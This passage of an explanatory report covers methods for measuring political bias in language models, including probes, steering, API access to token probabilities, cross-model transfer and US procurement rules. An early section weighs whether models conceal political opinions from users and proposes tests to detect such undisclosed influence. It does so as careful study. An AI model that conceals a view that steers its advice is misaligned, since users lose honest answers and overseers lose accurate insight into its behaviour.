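The researchers state that their findings don't imply that models have political preferences or beliefs. If activations predict the votes of older Canadians better than a model's word probabilities do, the model has information that its output doesn't fully express. Such a gap between internals and outputs doesn't by itself show that a model is hiding an opinion.

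### A concealed opinion or an unused judgement

The gap in Ministral could mean either that the model has political opinions and conceals them from users, or that it computes which side it would pick but doesn't use the result when it helps someone with a policy question.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is hard to apply to views on the minimum wage, because the right level is partly a matter of values. The use requirement is more helpful, because it requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output.

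Own influence (m) tests whether a model's own side affects its advice. If it does, the replies should lean that way on average, whoever is asking. On policy, Muse's m was 0.04 (95% interval -0.13 to 0.23), so its strong forced choices had no detectable effect on its advice. Ministral's was 0.30 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.45), a real but small effect on a scale from -4 to 4.

The second interpretation therefore fits the policy results better for both models. Pradhan and colleagues write that Muse "generally conceals a strong position", but people don't usually say that a civil servant who votes and gives ministers balanced advice is concealing anything. Muse also may not have a position outside the forced-choice test.

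The first interpretation has more support on moral questions, because the models' own sides had a larger effect and most critical replies didn't disclose a view. Even so, "concealed" suggests intent, which neither a probe nor a judge's score measures. "Undisclosed influence" describes the finding without assuming intent.

Experiments on role-play also show that a model's text can differ from its internals for innocent reasons. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who held some beliefs now known to be false. They used probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. Prompting the model to play a character reliably changed what it said but had little effect on how the probes rated those beliefs. Even fine-tuning the model on 300 examples of a character's answers moved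 the ratings only about 5% of the way from false to true.

These claims were factual rather than political, but a request for advocacy is similar because the user asks the model to write as someone who holds a given view. Nobody is misled if the model's activations still favour the other side. However, a user who wants advice and help thinking something through may reasonably expect to hear the strongest objections.

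Sturgeon and colleagues also told the model, after it had stated one of a character's beliefs, that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned model defended the belief only 14% of the time. A similar challenge could help separate the two interpretations in politics. After Ministral has supported a user's view on the minimum wage, the tester could ask whether it is sure. If Ministral backed down much more often when the user's view conflicted with its own forced choice, the stored judgement would be affecting the conversation, but only after the first reply.

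The tester could also ask the model directly whether it favours either side. If it answered no, but chose the same side under many wordings and promoted that side in its advice, the case that it conceals its opinion would be much stronger. The result might still differ between topics, so the tester would need to measure m separately for each kind of request.

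## Access, cost and how far results carry over

Pradhan and colleagues tested six models through their replies, but they could probe and steer only the three open-weight ones. The other three, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, run on services that don't let customers read activations. The table compares the methods on access and four other points, with costs from actual studies.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Models it can cover | What it reveals | Main source of error |
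|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Text | 620 short answers for ten runs of the Political Compass | Any chatbot | The side a model picks when it has to | Wording, response bias and cues about the asker |
| Requests graded by a model judge | Text | 2,700 replies per model in Anthropic's test, plus the grading | Any chatbot | Unequal help and slanted writing | The judge's own lean and strictness |
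| Ratings by people | Text | 10,007 raters for 24 models | Any chatbot | Whether readers on each side see a slant | Readers miss omissions, or see slant in accurate answers |
| Audit through users' accounts | Text, with volunteers' help | 160 volunteers, with each question sent four times | The live product | What personalisation changes | Unknown causes, and no exact repeat |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | One run per wording if the model doesn't reason first | Open-weight models and a few commercial ones | The odds of each permitted answer | A first word that doesn't match the full reply |
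| Linear probe | Activations | One GPU and 6.6 terabytes of activations for Tam | Open-weight models | Political information inside the model | Style, topic or reputation mistaken for ideology |
| Steering and ablation | Activations that the tester can change | A machine with eight GPUs for Pradhan and colleagues | Open-weight models | Whether a direction can change the replies | Damage to the model from large pushes |

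### What the computing costs

The behavioural part of the study by Pradhan and colleagues needed 24 replies per question, or 5,280 per model. If replies averaged 500 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be about $40 per model. Grading adds to that, because two judges scored each of the 3,960 replies that were not forced choices. Human raters cost far more, about $20,000 for 10,007 raters at an assumed $2 each.

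Tam's 6.6 terabytes make probing look more demanding than it is. Most of that space went on activations that the later analysis didn't need, since it used only the last token of each tweet. If each number takes up two bytes, those last-token activations come to:

190,491 tweets × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 50 gigabytes

This matches the figure Tam gives for them. A tester who saved only these numbers would need less than a hundredth of the space.

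Tam's final run took just over 50 hours on one Nvidia H200, a high-end GPU, much of it spent training 70 sparse autoencoders. Developing the method took more than 1,000 hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the final run would cost about $150 and the development more than $3,000. A tester who already knew the method and only wanted a probe would pay less than $150.

Memory is a tighter limit. Pradhan and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on one of them. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes and is too large for all eight together unless the tester rounds the weights to fewer digits.

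The cost of computing helps explain why researchers probe small open models instead of large open ones. They haven't probed the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and couldn't do so without the developer's permission, even with a larger budget.

### Which services still return token probabilities

Token probabilities used to be a partial way around this problem, because some companies returned them to any paying customer, but that has become less common. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, xAI's *Chat Completions* and a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. "Logprobs" are the logarithms of token probabilities.

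| Company | Token probabilities available | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can't turn reasoning off |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models, when called through the OpenAI-compatible interface |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.x models |
| xAI | Models older than Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.20 and newer |

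These pages don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so a tester would have to try those directly.

Google reversed its policy on log probabilities (logprobs) within about a year. It introduced them on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, when *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to two Gemini 3 previews had worked until the day of the post and now returned an error. J_Kvt later asked whether this was a bug and was told that the service was working as intended.

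Even when a service returns probabilities, they may reflect an unusual way of using the model. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons by default, and a tester has to turn reasoning off to get probabilities. The resulting score measures bias in answers given without reasoning, but many of Terra's users get answers the model gives after reasoning.

The tester also needs the probabilities of at least two words to compare "yes" with "no". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only the most likely token and gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another developer then got 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. Sending a few trial requests before a study would help catch such problems, especially with xAI, which ignores unsupported requests without an error message.

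Without probabilities, the tester has to sample answers repeatedly, and the newest services restrict the sampling settings. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when a model reasons, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1. These limits have little effect on measuring what users get, since most users never change the temperature, but they mean testers can't exactly repeat older studies that ran at temperature zero.

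The restrictions also affect grading. Anthropic scores even-handedness from the probabilities Claude gives each verdict. Outsiders who use Claude as the judge through the OpenAI-compatible interface can only count Claude's written verdicts, as Anthropic did when GPT-5 was the judge. They can't apply the 0.5 cut-off, so their scores may differ slightly from Anthropic's even on the same replies.

### The models people use and the models researchers probe

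Researchers can run output tests on almost any chatbot, including apps with memory and search tools. The political probes in studies by Kim, Tam, Hu, Zhang and their colleagues cover models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and those of Pradhan and colleagues cover models of up to 30 billion. Few people get their election information from any of these models.

Tam reasonably argues that small models are still informative about how models represent politics. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to examine completely, and if its partisan structure is already so clear, the remaining question is how larger models arrange that structure.

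It doesn't settle whether the structure affects the model's advice, which is what a user or regulator wants to know. Pradhan and colleagues found that the kind of push that reversed the replies of Qwen3.8-27B barely changed those of Muse Glimmer 30B. Since the result didn't carry over between two models of similar size, there is little basis for predicting it for GPT-6.2 Astra. Tam also accepts that larger or newer models might spread partisanship over several layers or resist steering, and that later training might remove some of the behaviour.

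A tester can still use open models to decide what to look for in closed ones. For example, a probe might detect a signal of disagreement with the user inside an open model before the model replies. The tester could then use the measure of own influence from the previous section to check whether a closed model's replies pull users towards one side. This measure needs only text, so it works equally well for Grok and Ministral. The result would show how the closed model behaves, but not why.

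### Why a direction doesn't transfer

Researchers cannot take the political direction from Llama and apply it to Qwen. The simplest obstacle is size, because two models may have different numbers of layers and heads, and activations of different lengths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, while Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so head 30 in layer 30 exists only in Llama.

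Matching sizes wouldn't solve the problem. Training starts from random weights, so the first number in one model's activation has no particular connection to the first number in another's. In the earlier example of a two-number head, the political direction was (0.6, −0.8). A socialist senator's name produced (−0.5, 0.5), which gave a reading of −0.7, and a libertarian's name produced (0.7, −0.1), which gave 0.5.

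Suppose a second model holds exactly the same information with the two numbers swapped. The names now produce (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.1, 0.7). The first model's direction gives:

socialist: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.7

libertarian: 0.6 × (−0.1) − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.62

The socialist now looks conservative and the libertarian looks liberal, although the second model distinguishes them as well as the first does. The tester has to fit a new probe, which here would find the direction (−0.8, 0.6).

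The procedure therefore carries over, but its raw scores don't. A reading of 0.16 in one model and 1 in another can't show which is further right, because the two probes may have different zeros and different spreads. One way to compare them is to take readings from a Democratic and a Republican text in each model and use those as fixed points:

position = (default reading − Democratic reading) / (Republican reading − Democratic reading)

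A score of 0 matches the Democratic text and a score of 1 matches the Republican text. Suppose the first model's readings are 0.10 for the Democratic text, 0.34 for the Republican text and 0.16 for the default reply. Its position is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.34 − 0.10) = 0.25. If the second model's readings are −2, 6 and 1, in the same order, its position is 3 / 8, or about 0.38, which is somewhat further right on this scale.

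The two models should process the same partisan texts. If each model writes its own, one that caricatures Republicans will stretch its scale. In the second model, a caricature that raised the Republican reading from 6 to 10 would lower the default reply's position from 0.38 to 0.25, even if the reply stayed the same.

### Congress and the European Parliament

A direction that tracks one country's politics might also fail to track another's in the same model. Earlier benchmarks based on parliamentary votes compared models' answers with those of European parties. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, searched the internals of three models for the left–right positions of individual members of the European Parliament.

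The study used 695 members from 15 countries who sat between 1999 and 2004. Their scores were estimated from their votes in the chamber with a method similar to DW-NOMINATE. Nourji probed each attention head with the method Kim and colleagues had used for Congress.

The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for the best head under each condition.

| Politicians and prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
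|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, three sessions in 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names, with a request to spell them backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

All three models hold some information about European ideology, but much less than about American ideology. A correlation of 0.415 accounts for about 17% of the variation in the members' rank order, compared with 73% for 0.854. The probes worked well on members of Congress from the same years, so the age of the data isn't the main reason. Nourji suggests that the models' English training text mentions European members less often, much of the writing about them is in other languages, and Europe's left–right scale may not match the American one. The study can't separate these explanations.

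The weaker result doesn't mean the models are less biased about European politics. A model with little information about a Portuguese socialist could still favour Portuguese socialists' policies when asked about them.

For each model, Nourji then ranked all the heads by how well they predicted scores in Congress, ranked them again for the European Parliament and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for Llama-2, 0.92 for Llama-3.1 and 0.88 for Qwen, close to the 0.95 to 0.99 between different sessions of Congress. Shuffling the politicians' scores brought the correlations between rankings below 0.25. The rankings from the backwards-spelling task correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62.

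The same heads therefore tend to hold ideological information about both places. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure but doesn't claim that the models use it when they generate text.

However, a head that ranks both Americans and Europeans well may use a different direction for each. Each Llama head produces 128 numbers, so the two directions could be at right angles. The direct test would be to fit a probe on Congress and use it, unchanged, to rank the Europeans. If it ranked them nearly as well as a probe fitted on Europeans, the models would have something like a common left–right scale.

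The backwards-spelling control is also weaker than it looks, because it changes the task as well as removing the politics, while the American and European prompts are nearly identical. Some of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 could come from the wording alone. A better control would keep the political prompt and have the probes predict something unrelated to ideology, such as the politician's year of birth. If the same heads predicted that best, they would probably hold information about people in general.

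Country is another possible confound for Europe. A probe could learn that names from one country tend to belong to members on the right, without learning anything about each member's views. Nourji recommends separate analyses by country, which would also show whether the result depends on a few countries that English-language text covers well.

### Other sizes, base models and later releases

A result for one member of a model family is weak evidence about the others. Haller and colleagues found that the errors they measured changed with model size, and Gurgurov and colleagues found the same for political lean. Fitted probes are better for comparing the internals of models of different sizes, because subtracting average activations worked much less well in the smallest models that Hu and colleagues tested.

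Internal methods may carry over better between the base and chat versions of a model than between unrelated models. The chat version starts from the base version's weights, so their activation spaces are probably much more alike, and a direction fitted in one may partly work in the other. The tester can check whether the old probe still separates left-wing from right-wing texts in the new version, but should also recheck the probe's zero point, since later training can shift every reading by the same amount. Tam proposes comparing the two versions to find out at what stage of training a partisan adjustment enters. Nourji tested only chat versions, so it is unclear whether the overlap between Congress and the European Parliament exists before chat training.

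The chatbot's behaviour still has to be tested separately, because Haller and colleagues found that chat training sometimes reversed the direction of a model's errors.

Successive releases of a commercial product are harder to compare, because customers rarely know how much the developer changed. Average positions alone would not have revealed the change that Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. OpenAI recommends that developers moving from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra run both on representative tasks at the same reasoning level. This is good advice for political tests too, since the effect of a different reasoning level could otherwise be mistaken for a political difference between the models.

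A product can also change while keeping the same name. xAI returns a code with each reply, which developers can use to monitor changes to its system, but Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface always leaves the field for that code empty. Testers can partly make up for this by repeating a small set of questions on several dates. With open-weight models, they can record the exact version of the weights, as Pradhan and colleagues did.

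A study's text and activations may come from different copies of a model. Pradhan and colleagues collected Ministral's replies through a commercial service and its activations from downloaded weights. Any difference between the copies is probably small, but a study that compares outputs with internals should ideally take both from the same copy.

### What the US government asks vendors to show

Governments that buy AI could demand more access than researchers get, but under its rules the US government mostly asks for documents instead. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally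 build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Under the order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, must, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose specific model weights. New contracts must include the two principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated these principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays the cost of shutting the system down.

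The budget office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies should obtain four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes how the product works and its known limits
- resources that help people use the product
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Agencies that need more detail can ask about training, evaluations, the controls available to the customer and changes made by other companies. The memo also advises them not to compel vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures, so federal contracts signed since then should reflect the two principles.

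Output tests suit these rules well because a vendor can run one and submit the results. An agency can also repeat the test on the product it is buying, using its own system prompt. Probes suit the rules less well because an agency can't run one without the model's weights. A vendor could fit a probe and report the result, but the agency would have to trust the vendor's choice of texts, layer and zero point.

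None of the methods directly tests the neutrality principle, because that principle concerns what developers intended. A left-leaning score could come from an instruction in the system prompt, from the raters who judged answers during training, or from web text that nobody selected for its politics. Training records and system prompts are better evidence of intent than a questionnaire or a probe, but weaker evidence of how the model behaves. An agency that cares about both intent and behavior therefore needs the documents and an output test.

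### Outside assessors with inside access

Outside assessors could examine a closed model's activations by working inside the company, which would not have to release the weights. An embedded assessor with access close to an employee's could fit a probe, steer the model and publish the results. The assessor would need permission to run new experiments as well as to read the company's own reports.

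Political bias isn't the usual reason for such access. *Expanding External Access*, for example, argues for it as a way to test for dangerous capabilities. A company would have to agree to include political bias in the assessor's scope, and the assessor would need the right to publish an unfavourable result. A useful first task would be to repeat Pradhan and colleagues' probing and steering on a closed model such as Grok 4.6.
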